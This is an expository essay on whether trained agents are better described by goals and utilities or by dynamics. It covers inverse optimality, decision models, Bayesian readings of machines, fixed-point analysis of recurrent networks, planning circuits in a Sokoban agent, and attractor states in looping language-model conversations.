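With k = 1.5, the system is still stable, but a cost that fits it would need q/r = −0.75. Being away from 0 would then have to lower the cost, so no cost of this form with a non-negative q fits. The total of x² is 1 with k = 1.5 and 0.5 with k = 2, and the total of u² is 2.25 with k = 1.5 and 2 with k = 2. The weaker controller brings the state back to 0 so slowly that it uses more effort as well. Its strategy is therefore dominated, even though it returns the state to 0 every time.

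In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that, for linear systems with one control variable, a stable law is optimal if and only if its return difference has a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. To find the return difference, we cut the feedback loop, send in a signal and subtract what comes back from what we sent. In the example, this means k must be at least 2.

We can also use the condition to judge how well feedback protects the system from faults in its own parts. Suppose a constant error in the control signal holds the state a little away from 0. If the actuator's strength changes by 1 percent, this displacement changes by about 2 percent when k = 1.5, but by half a percent when k = 3. A controller that meets the condition in this example, and is therefore optimal in this sense, can also lose almost half its gain k without becoming unstable, which stability alone does not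 guarantee.

But the result depends on which costs we allow. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, point out that the cost (u + kx)² fits any k. This cost is 0 exactly when u = −kx, which is what the controller already does, so this is the same as Shah's recipe. They also prove the less trivial result that every stabilizing linear law is optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive whenever x or u is not 0, provided the cost can include a term that multiplies x by u. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, had already shown that with such cross terms, every linear system with this kind of feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost.

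For k = 1.5, one such cost is

(x + u)² + x²/4

This cost is less contrived than it looks, because x + u is the speed of x. The controller minimizes a mixture of speed and distance from 0, which is a reasonable aim for someone carrying a full cup. The same controller would be wasteful if we cared about effort instead of smoothness. So a stable controller may not be optimal for a cost we name in advance. If we can choose any quadratic cost afterwards, calling the controller optimal adds nothing to calling it stable.

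Under the original conditions, the cost and the equation of motion predict exactly the same trajectories, so we have to change the conditions to find out whether the cost adds any information. Suppose the drift doubles, so that dx/dt = 2x + u. An agent that minimizes 3x² + u² and knows about the change will raise k from 3 to about 4.6. The agent with the full cup will raise it from 1.5 to 2.5. A fixed mechanism will keep its old k, and a k of 1.5 is now too small to keep the system stable.

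*Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers* (Krstić and Bhan, 2026) shows how to turn a Lyapunov function into a cost for a broad class of nonlinear systems. In the example, suppose V = x²/2 must fall at a rate of at least x²/2. The weakest control that achieves this is u = −1.5x. For a quadratic penalty on effort, the method doubles the control to u = −3x, which is optimal for the cost x²/2 + u²/6. The lowest possible total cost from any starting state then equals V at that state.

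Here the Lyapunov function measures the cost still to come, but only because the engineer added a penalty on effort that wasn't in the original dynamics. The resulting cost functions can also be hard to recognize as anyone's goal. For example, the one that Karafyllis and colleagues constructed for a moving tank of sloshing liquid has nine terms for the state alone.

### A theory of choice that takes time

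In 1993, the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend went in the other direction, starting with expected utility and adding assumptions until they had an equation of motion. Van Gelder used the resulting model, decision field theory, as an example of a dynamical model of thinking.

In the two-corridor example, the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the door in the short corridor is open. Busemeyer and Townsend assume that attention moves between the possible outcomes. When the agent thinks about an open door, the short corridor seems better by 3 (10 against 7), and when it thinks about a shut door, the short corridor seems worse by 7 (0 against 7). If it thinks about the open door 80 percent of the time, the average comparison is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1, which is the difference between the corridors' expected utilities of 8 and 7.

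The agent adds up these momentary comparisons until the total, its preference P, reaches a threshold or time runs out. P can start away from 0 because of habit or past experience, and it can fade or grow by itself. The update equation is

P(t + h) = (1 − λh)P(t) + δh + noise

Here h is a short interval of time, δ is the average comparison per unit of time, and the noise comes from shifts of attention. The rate λ is positive if P fades and negative if P reinforces itself.

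Suppose λ is 0, P starts at 0, and the agent takes the short corridor if P is positive when time runs out. The agent takes the short corridor 89 percent of the time after 25 separate moments of attention, and 99 percent of the time after 100. Now suppose habit favors the long corridor, so P starts at −25. The agent then takes the short corridor only 11 percent of the time after 10 moments, but 97 percent of the time after 100.

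So the agent's preference reverses when it has to hurry. A static theory that assigns fixed utilities and adds random errors can explain why hurried choices are closer to 50–50, but not why they favor the other option. Busemeyer and Townsend used their equation to explain experiments in which people's preferences reversed under time pressure.

The equation also explains why people take longer to choose between two bad options than between two good ones. As someone gets closer to choosing a bad option, its drawbacks weigh more and push the preference back, which makes λ larger. Without noise, a positive λ gives P an attractor at δ/λ. If this attractor lies below the threshold, the person decides only if chance shifts in attention push P over the threshold.

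People also often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but ask for more money to give up the unlikely one. No single utility function can produce both responses. In decision field theory, people set a price by comparing the gamble with one sum after another until they prefer neither. If they start with a high sum and stop early, they set too high a price on a gamble with a large prize.

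Most of these findings were known before the theory was proposed, and the theory has several parameters that expected utility lacks. But the same parameters have to fit both how often people choose each option and how long they take, so the theory is easier to refute than one that predicts only choices. Expected utility remains in the theory as the average push on the preference, but the options no longer have a fixed ranking, because their ranking depends on where the process starts and how long it runs.

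### Evidence that adds up to a decision

Stopping early can be reasonable, because more information isn't always worth the effort of gathering it. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for deciding between two hypotheses. We update the odds after each observation and stop as soon as they reach a fixed limit in either direction. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

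*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes a machine that can track the odds between two hypotheses by counting. Its inputs are +1 and −1, and its state k is their running total. The hypotheses, equally likely at first, are that 75 percent of the inputs are +1 and that 75 percent are −1. Each +1 triples the odds in favor of the first hypothesis and each −1 divides them by 3, so the odds are always 3^k.

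If we stop the machine when k reaches 3 or −3, the odds are 27 to 1 and the decision is wrong 1 time in 28. On average this takes about 5.6 inputs. A majority vote over a fixed number of inputs would need 11 to be at least as accurate.

Drift-diffusion models, which psychologists use to model quick decisions, carry out Wald's test in continuous time. A quantity x starts at 0 and moves at an average rate of m if one hypothesis is true and −m if the other is. Random noise adds a variance of σ² per unit of time. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the log odds in favor of the first are 2mx/σ². A process that stops at fixed values of x therefore stops at fixed odds, as Wald's test does. Decision field theory with λ = 0 has the same form when its time steps are very short.

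The match holds only under certain conditions. If λ is positive, the process gives less weight to old evidence and so differs from Wald's test, though this may be sensible when the truth can change. If some decisions are harder than others and the agent can't tell in advance which, fixed limits are generally no longer optimal. The equation also doesn't explain why the limits are where they are, because that requires knowing how bad errors and delays are.

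We can't infer the counter's beliefs from its motion either. Suppose the two hypotheses are that 60 percent of the inputs are +1 or that 60 percent are −1. The odds are then 1.5^k, so for the same machine, k = 3 corresponds to 77 percent confidence instead of 96 percent.

### Reading beliefs and goals into a physical system

Virgo and colleagues give a general condition for treating a machine's states as beliefs. We assign each state a set of probabilities for some hidden fact, and choose a model of how that fact produces the machine's inputs. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the new state's probabilities are the ones we get by using Bayes's rule to revise the old state's probabilities in light of that input. The condition doesn't restrict how the machine responds to inputs that have zero probability under the model.

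The counter meets the condition for both pairs of hypotheses. Its beliefs don't have to be true, because it can update consistently using a bad model. For example, if someone feeds it +1 and −1 alternately, its odds will keep switching between even and 3 to 1, and will never reflect the pattern.

Every machine satisfies the condition if we give all its states the same belief, but a more interesting assignment can be hard to find. Suppose the counter sometimes adds 2 when it should add 1. Then k + 1 and k + 2 can both follow from the same state and input, so they must have the same belief. This is true for every k, so all the states must have the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove a similar result for finite machines: if any input can take the machine from any state to any other, only trivial assignments are consistent. A tiny chance of a random fault could therefore rule out every useful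 assignment, which suggests the condition is too strict for real hardware.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the condition to goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time but can't see the state of the world directly. A machine counts as solving one if the beliefs assigned to the machine's states are consistent and its output in each state is the best action given that state's belief. The rewards are part of the observer's interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

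They illustrate this with a problem from the engineer Edward Sondik. The machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the world is in state 1 instead of state 2. Suppose m is 0, meaning certainty that the world is in state 2, and the machine takes action 1. According to the model, the world now moves to state 1 with probability 0.5. The next input is "1" with probability 0.2 if the world is in state 1 and 0.6 if it is in state 2. If that input arrives, Bayes's rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's update rule also changes m to 0.25.

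The machine takes action 1 when m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. An agent that considered only the next step would switch at 0.2, so we can explain the lower cutoff by saying the machine takes the future into account. But the machine only applies a formula to m and compares the result with a number.

We could also consider only a system's behavior, not its internals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat a system as if it were trying to make some event happen at least once. This approach has the same weakness as Shah's recipe, because any deterministic behavior is optimal for a system that believes any other action would permanently prevent the event. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers no way to decide which interpretation is better.

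Their work also shows that it can be hard to separate an agent's beliefs from its goals. Suppose an agent's first move succeeds 90 percent of the time, but the agent can't tell whether it did. Action A would succeed next if the first move succeeded, but only action B would succeed if it failed. If the agent needs just one success, it should choose B. An observer who didn't know that one success was enough might conclude that the agent expected its first move to have failed, when it considered this only 10 percent likely.

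To get the right action from updated beliefs, McGregor and colleagues update them as if the agent had not yet succeeded. They can also update in the ordinary way if they redefine the goal so that only the first success counts. The agent behaves the same way in both cases.

Limited memory can also make translation harder. For example, suppose a driver has to take the second of two exits but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. The best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds 25 percent of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this type, no beliefs that follow the update rule they use fit the best policy. This could matter for trained networks without a memory, such as Dash's grid agent.

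### What active inference adds

Active inference, an approach from theoretical neuroscience, describes goals as probabilities too. Levine compares it with expected utility. The agent has a goal distribution g, which gives high probabilities to the observations it wants. A creature that wants a body temperature of 37 degrees treats being cold as a surprise, and it puts on a coat to make its prediction come true. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

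expected log g(observations) + expected information about hidden states

(Researchers usually reverse the signs and minimize the result, which they call expected free energy.) Without the information term, this is expected utility with log g as the utility function. The corridor agent's utilities of 10, 7 and 0 translate into probabilities of about 95 percent for an early arrival, 5 percent for a late one and 0.004 percent for failure.

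The information term can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.65 that the door is open. The short corridor then has an expected utility of 6.5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility takes the long one. But trying the short corridor would also reveal whether the door is open, which adds about 0.65 nats and brings its total to 7.15. An agent that counts this information therefore takes the short corridor, even if it will never use what it learns. Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, since a full expected-utility calculation would count information only when it could improve a later choice.

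Adding information to utility also makes the scale of the utilities matter. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, dividing the corridor agent's utilities by 10 doesn't change its preferences between lotteries, so an agent that maximizes expected utility still switches to the short corridor when the door's chance of being open passes 0.7. With the information term, the agent switches at about 0.63 on the original scale but at 0.2 on the smaller one. Any translation from expected utility to active inference therefore has to include a value for information, which can't be derived from the preferences alone.

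Active inference also allows approximate beliefs. Applying Bayes's rule exactly often takes too much computation, so the agent chooses the best approximation from a simpler set of beliefs. This makes the approach more realistic than Biehl and Virgo's condition, which requires every update to be exact.

A well-known objection is that an agent that minimizes surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine gives the standard answers that the agent measures surprise against its goals and also values information. These answer the objection, but the goal distribution then replaces the utility function, and someone still has to find out what that distribution is.

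The free energy principle is more disputed. It is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's much broader claim that physical systems in general can appear to infer what lies outside them. In the versions that Virgo and colleagues examine, the system and its surroundings have settled into a stable statistical pattern. For each state of the boundary between them, theorists pair the average internal state with the average external state, then treat the internal state as a belief centered on the paired external state. Under a similar pairing, an angle of 60 degrees in the governor's arms would count as a belief that the spindle is turning at about 7 radians per second.

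But pairing averages doesn't guarantee that the beliefs update correctly on new evidence. Virgo and colleagues don't know whether these versions satisfy any condition like their own, even an approximate one. They also note that one standard account of the principle has known problems and that a later version changes its assumptions.

Another difficulty is that the original versions derive a system's model of the world from the world itself, so the model can't be wrong, and we couldn't say that the delivery drone has a mistaken map. Biehl and Virgo allow a system's model to differ from its surroundings, as does some more recent work on the free energy principle. We need to allow for this difference when we describe a network that learned in one environment and now operates in another.

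## Fixed points and plans inside small trained agents

The counter that Virgo and colleagues interpreted as a reasoner follows a one-line rule, so we can check an interpretation against everything the counter can do. We can also inspect a trained network's rule through its weights, but there may be thousands or millions of them. Researchers have still worked out much of how a few small networks work. For these networks, we can compare the dynamical and expected-utility descriptions without guessing at the mechanism.

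### Finding where a network stands still

To analyze a recurrent network as a dynamical system, researchers usually start by looking for its fixed points. If they just run the network until it settles, they find attractors but miss the unstable fixed points, which often lie on the borders between basins. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds both. Let x be the list of the network's activations and F(x) their rates of change, and define

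q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

The quantity q is half the square of the state's speed, so it is 0 at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The researcher picks a starting state and has a computer adjust it in small steps to reduce q.

The earlier example, dx/dt = 4x − x³, has attractors at 2 and −2 and an unstable fixed point at 0. If we start at x = 0.5 and lower q, we reach 0 instead of 2, because the speed falls toward 0. Starting points above about 1.15 lead to 2, so a search from many starting points finds all three fixed points.

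The next step is to linearize, which means replacing the rule near each fixed point with a simpler one that makes the rate of change proportional to the displacement. For a single variable, the constant of proportionality is the slope of the right-hand side, here 4 at x = 0 and −8 at the attractors. A network with many activations has many directions of displacement, each with its own rate of growth or decay. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with two variables:

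dx/dt = (1 − x²)y
dy/dt = x/2 − y

The state (0, 0) is a saddle because displacements from it shrink along one line, at a rate of about 1.37, and grow along another, at a rate of about 0.37. A state that passes near the saddle slows down and then moves toward one of the two attractors, (1, ½) or (−1, −½). *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem that the linear rule gives the right qualitative picture close enough to a fixed point, as long as displacements in every direction either grow or decay.

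Sussillo and Barak also keep states where q is small but not 0. For example, if dx/dt = x² + 0.01, x never stops, but it takes about 29 units of time to get from −1 to 1 and spends about 22 of them between −0.2 and 0.2. A search for only true fixed points would miss this slow region.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs carries occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the matching output has to keep the sign of the latest pulse until another arrives. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen are saddles with a single unstable direction, and two are less stable and have no obvious use. When they gradually strengthened a pulse that flips one bit, the network's state came closer and closer to a saddle, until at some strength it crossed to the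 new memory.

"It wants each output to match the latest pulse" describes this network well on its own task, but we can't use that description to predict how the network will respond to a pulse of 0.4, which never occurs in the task. We can predict the response from the saddle, because the bit flips only if the pulse pushes the state past the border that runs through the saddle.

The eight attractors are memories, though, and we wouldn't call any of them a goal. The same is true of the attractors in networks that judge whether a review is favorable. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found that such networks have a line of nearly stationary states, on which they can hold a running total of the evidence.

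### One evolved agent, analyzed twice

Randall Beer, who doubted that any fact could settle whether an agent is a computer or a dynamical system, builds agents with only a few simulated neurons. He evolves them by artificial selection, making slightly altered copies of the networks that do best at a task. By 1999, Beer and his collaborators had evolved agents that could walk, follow a chemical trail, learn, and tell objects apart.

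In 2007, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer studied an agent that smells a cue and must then open its mouth if the food is edible and keep it shut if not. Which smell goes with edible food changes without warning, so the agent has to relearn the rule during its lifetime. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. The researchers held the inputs constant to find the attractors, then recorded the state at the end of every smell and every reward or punishment. The recorded states fell into separate clusters. The researchers linked these clusters and described the agent's behavior as a machine with a few discrete states and two cycles, one for each rule. The dynamical analysis had produced the kind of step-by-step description that van Gelder wanted to replace. The agent doesn't need to reach any of its attractors, and settling into one would slow its response to the next change.

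Beer and Paul Williams made a more direct comparison in 2015. In their task, two objects of different sizes fall toward an agent, one after the other. The agent has to catch the second object if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise, so it needs to retain some trace of the first object's size.

For the dynamical analysis, Beer and Williams treated the sensory input at each moment as a control parameter, found the attractors for that input, and put the resulting snapshots in order. (Van Gelder treated the engine's speed the same way in the equation for the governor's arms.) Early in the second object's fall, every trajectory heads toward a single attractor. Later, a bifurcation leaves two attractors, and the trajectories separate into a bundle that ends in catching and a bundle that ends in avoiding.

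The other analysis used information theory. Suppose the first object is equally likely to be large or small. If a neuron's activity always shows which it was, the neuron carries 1 bit of information about the size. If the activity indicates the correct size 90 percent of the time, the neuron carries about 0.53 bits. Beer and Williams measured such quantities at each moment, so they could follow information about both sizes through the neurons until it combined into a decision.

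Beer, in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, calls information theory and dynamical systems theory lenses, and thinks we should ask what we can learn from each instead of which is right. That seems correct for this agent, since both analyses describe the same activity and can't contradict each other. But they aren't interchangeable, because an amount of information is an average over many trials, and we can't use it to predict where the agent will end up if we nudge a neuron halfway through one of them. We can predict that from the attractors, and use the information analysis to help choose which neuron to nudge, and when.

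Neither analysis is a utility description. Information theory supplies something like the belief half of one, because it shows what information about the world the agent's neurons carry, but it leaves out what the agent is trying to achieve. Beer also reports that selection produced some strategies that depend heavily on the agent's body and others that hardly do. An analysis of the neurons alone would not fully explain the strategies that depend on the body.

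These agents also weaken the objection that dynamical models only describe behavior without explaining it. Zednik (2011) argues that Beer's account of an earlier agent that sorted objects into categories resembles a mechanistic explanation in a way that the two-finger model doesn't.

### Small networks that predict choices

Psychologists often explain choices with models that are close to utility descriptions. Reinforcement-learning models update an estimate of each option's value, and Bayesian models update the probability that each option is better. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) compared more than 30 such models with recurrent networks trained to predict individual animals' choices.

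In one task, a monkey chooses between two options. One gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, until the rates switch without warning. For a Bayesian, a success with option 1 and a failure with option 2 are equally strong evidence that option 1 is better. Each result is 7/3 times as likely if that is true, so each adds ln(7/3), or about 0.85, to the log odds. In a simple reinforcement-learning model, a failure with option 2 lowers only the estimated value of option 2.

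A phase portrait shows this difference. It plots the change in the monkey's preference against its current preference, with a separate curve for each result. The preference is the log odds of choosing option 1, so 0 means indifference and 2 means choosing option 1 about 88 percent of the time. Where a curve crosses zero, repeating that result leaves the preference unchanged. The Bayesian model has attractors at a strong preference for either option. The reinforcement-learning model has another attractor at indifference, which it approaches after repeated failures.

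A network with a single unit, fitted to one monkey, also moved toward indifference after failures, which suggests that the monkey was not reasoning like a Bayesian. But the network's phase portrait had features that none of the standard models has, such as a learning speed that depended on the monkey's current preference. In a network with two units, the value of the chosen option drifted after a failure toward the value of the other option instead of toward zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a reinforcement-learning model, it predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network.

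In every animal task, the networks predicted held-out choices better than any classical model with the same number of changing variables, and one to four units were enough. For people, whose tasks were more complicated, 5 to 20 units worked best. Some of the improvements were small, and the networks had 4 to 40 times as many adjustable parameters as the classical models. Without data from other subjects, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from an animal to outperform those models. The held-out choices also came from the same tasks, so we can't tell from them which model would predict best after the rules changed. If we want accuracy with few assumptions, the best description of that monkey may be the reinforcement-learning model with the added drift. That model describes the monkey in terms of values, though the researchers discovered the drift by studying dynamics.

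Ji-An and colleagues also analyzed a network that had learned to earn rewards itself. In its task, each of two actions usually leads to a particular state, and the chance of a reward in each state changes from time to time. Earlier researchers had concluded from the network's behavior that it computed each action's value using a model of where the action leads. Its phase portrait looked more like that of a Bayesian agent with a single belief about which state is better, though the match wasn't exact because the network's state also retained traces of earlier inputs. The dynamical analysis therefore supported describing the network in terms of beliefs, but not the beliefs that the earlier researchers had proposed.

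### Plans in a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Because the player can't pull, one bad push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. A recurrent network called DRC learns the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves will do. It has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. It solves more levels if it has extra time before its first move, which led researchers to suspect that it plans.

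Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Each layer of their agent has 32 activations for each square of the board. The researchers trained simple probes to predict from these 32 numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn on the board, formed paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a longer path that worked replaced one that led nowhere. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

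To test whether these plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the next step. When they edited the agent's own planned path, it solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the layer. When they edited a box's planned path, the success rate was 56 to 81 percent. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded on average 28 to 34 percent of the time for the agent's path and 4 to 32 percent for the box's. Results varied widely between untrained probes, so simply disrupting the short route may sometimes be enough to redirect the agent or box.

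Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a network of this kind builds its plans. They examined all 96 of its channels, each a grid of activations with one value per square. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high value at a square means roughly "a box or the agent will go this way from here". Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the channels for boxes made the agent take a different next action 86 percent of the time.

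The weights between the channels extend the paths. If a box is due to move right from one square, these weights also raise the "right" activation on the next square, and similar weights extend paths backward from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Competing routes for the same box suppress each other. Let x be the difference between their activations. Then x = 0 is unstable and a small difference grows, much as in dx/dt = rx − x³ when r is positive. After Taufeeque and colleagues removed the suppressing connections, both routes stayed active, as if r had fallen below zero.

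The two descriptions of the network's preference for short routes can lead to different predictions. The training reward falls by 0.1 for each step, so "it maximizes reward" correctly predicts that the agent will usually take the shorter route. But the path channels don't represent length. The agent takes whichever route connects a box to a target first. If paths grow by one square from each end on every pass, a route of 6 squares joins up after 3 passes and a route of 10 squares after 5. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the *longer* of two routes, which someone who knew only the reward would not have predicted.

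They conclude that the network is a learned optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective. This seems right, since the network constructs candidate routes, discards the ones that fail and acts on the one that remains. The evidence for evaluation in Bush and colleagues' paper came mostly from watching examples, but the spreading negative activations supply a mechanism. The search is also a dynamical process, and its details explain exceptions that the objective doesn't explain. The objective is narrow, though, and much of it is built into the connections. The network couldn't be applied to other problems the way a general planning program could.

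### Testing these agents for goals

The square-root program and the marble failed the test of finding a new route around an obstacle. The Sokoban agent did much better. Bush and colleagues found that it formed plans in levels where walls appeared and disappeared, and in levels with more boxes and targets than usual. It is harder to say whether the agent returns to its goal after a disturbance, because a single push can put the goal permanently out of reach. But it recovers from some disturbances to its plan, since it still solved levels where the researchers had edited out the short route.

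The agent can pursue different targets when a new level puts them on different squares, which Dash's grid agent could not reliably do with its exits. The edits to its activations are weaker evidence that it is retargetable, because they changed the route but the boxes still ended up on the ordinary targets. To show that the target itself is stored somewhere, an edit would have to make the agent push a box to a square that isn't a target.

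The maze network of 2023 came closer to that. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one point in the network, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. They replaced this activity with activity from a different maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where it has to choose between the cheese and the corner. That move changed 40 percent of the time when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and 11 percent of the time when the cheese was in the same place.

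Their control over the agent was partial. On small mazes, editing one channel made the agent take each step of the direct path to a chosen square with an average probability of about 0.65, and editing all 11 raised this to about 0.70. At those averages, the agent would walk a ten-step path straight to the square about 1 percent of the time with one channel edited and 3 percent with all 11, though it might also get there by a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

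The maze agent's behavior was also awkward to explain with a simple utility description. An agent that likes cheese and dislikes walking should care how many steps away the cheese is. Straight-line distance also influenced this agent, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps. They interpret this as a goal that becomes active when the agent sees cheese nearby.

A goal can be readable from a network's activations without guiding what the network does. Jin Nakamura and Yuichi Katori demonstrate this with a model of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning. In *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026), a recurrent network briefly receives one of eight goals on a 5-by-5 grid, waits, and then has to make several moves toward it. The network's internal connections are random, and training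 changes only the connections to its outputs. In one version, the internal connections also temporarily strengthen or weaken with use.

During the wait, the goal was easy to read from the activations with or without these temporary changes. But when Nakamura and Katori added noise to the network's state, the success rate fell from 75.8 to 49.5 percent without the changes and only from 91.8 to 89.2 percent with them. They therefore distinguish a goal representation, which is information about the goal, from goal-conditioned dynamics, in which later states and actions depend on the goal. Under noise, only the dynamics differed between the network with the changes and the network without them. The grid had no obstacles, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network could have found another route.

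Taufeeque and colleagues report that earlier probes for the Sokoban agent's own movements drew partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing the network with those probes changed the agent's action only 21 percent of the time, while editing the path channels directly worked 53 percent of the time. Researchers who find a goal with a probe therefore still have to change it and check whether the agent's behavior changes.

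### What doesn't scale

A complete list of attractors quickly becomes too long to be useful. A network that remembers 3 bits needs 8 attractors, but one that remembers 20 bits in the same way needs more than a million. The description "each output matches the latest pulse" is the same length for 20 bits as for 3. Large systems need a description that treats their parts separately, whether it is written in terms of goals or dynamics.

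Searches can also miss fixed points. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) still uses Sussillo and Barak's method, accepting a state as a fixed point if q is below 10⁻¹⁰, but a strict threshold doesn't help find points that no search came near. According to *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024), a different approximate method failed to find all 17 fixed points of a network with only 128 units. The same paper offers an exact method, but it works only if the network has an unusually simple pattern of connections.

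Language models pose a more basic problem because a search for fixed points holds the input constant and applies the same rule repeatedly, and neither a transformer's layers nor its text-generating loop does this. Researchers can instead look for attractors in a summary of the text, but they then lose the direct connection between an attractor and the weights that produce it.

The Sokoban network was also easier to analyze because its activations form a grid that lines up with the board, so the researchers could see a plan by looking at the right channel. Even so, they could find no meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. A language model that plans an essay or a piece of software has no board for its activations to line up with. Researchers have traced some of the steps language models take to produce particular outputs, but Taufeeque and colleagues note that even the most extensive of these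 explanations hold only for the prompts studied, while an explanation based on weights applies to every input. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are optimizing a goal internally.

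## Where language models settle in long conversations

A language model that answers one question and stops has no long-run behavior to study. It acquires some when its output becomes part of its next input. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, describes such a loop with two lines:

Y_t ~ P(· | X_t)

X_{t+1} = N(X_t, Y_t)

The state of the loop at step t, X_t, is the text the model can see. The model, P, samples new text, Y_t, and the update rule, N, determines the next state from X_t and Y_t. An append rule adds the new text to the end of the old, a replace rule keeps only the new text, and a dialog rule adds the new text as one speaker's turn. Whoever builds the loop chooses the rule, so an attractor is a property of the model and the rule together.

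### Paraphrases that alternate

Attractors are easiest to see under a replace rule, because the same text can come back. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. A sentence can be reworded in many ways, but the models soon began to alternate between two wordings. In one run, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", and then called it a safeguard again.

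The researchers measured this by edit distance, roughly the share of a text that has to change to turn it into another. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased whole paragraphs, a text differed from its direct paraphrase by 68 percent, but from the paraphrase of that paraphrase by about 20 percent.

The instruction largely explains the cycle. It asks for the same meaning in different words, and the text from one step earlier fits well and uses wording to which the model has already assigned high probability. When Wang and colleagues showed a model the last two texts and asked for something different from both, it settled into a cycle of three steps, the shortest that the new instruction allows.

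These cycles also withstand some disturbance. In one test, the researchers altered 5 percent of the text after every round. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms and to 0.62 when they swapped words around. The alternation also continued when they switched prompts or models at random between rounds. But they usually generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, which favored repetition. The cycle weakened when they chose a candidate at random.

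Each starting sentence leads to its own pair of texts, so there may be about as many attractors as sentences. That gives us no reason to think a model is trying to reach any of them.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The best-known attractor in a dialog loop has content of its own. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Researchers had connected two instances of the model and given them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or near-empty messages standing for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared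 an average of about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training. In automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 percent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

Later models settle into different endings. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports on 200 such conversations for each of several models. The blissful ending occurred in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57 percent of the time. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended in circular discussion about being unable to end the conversation.

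A long conversation can end strangely for reasons other than an attractor. In the discussion of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a commenter looked at a conversation in which Claude Opus 4.5 began to call itself the facilitator. The model's reply opened with a marker that normally introduces the user's turn, so it may have confused the two speakers.

### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations. They had pairs of models debate 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon Go, for 20 turns each. They told one model to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. The debaters were either two copies of the same model (self-play) or two different models (mixed play). The researchers subtracted the average embedding for each topic from the embedding of each reply on that topic, so the result reflected how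 a model argued more than what it argued about.

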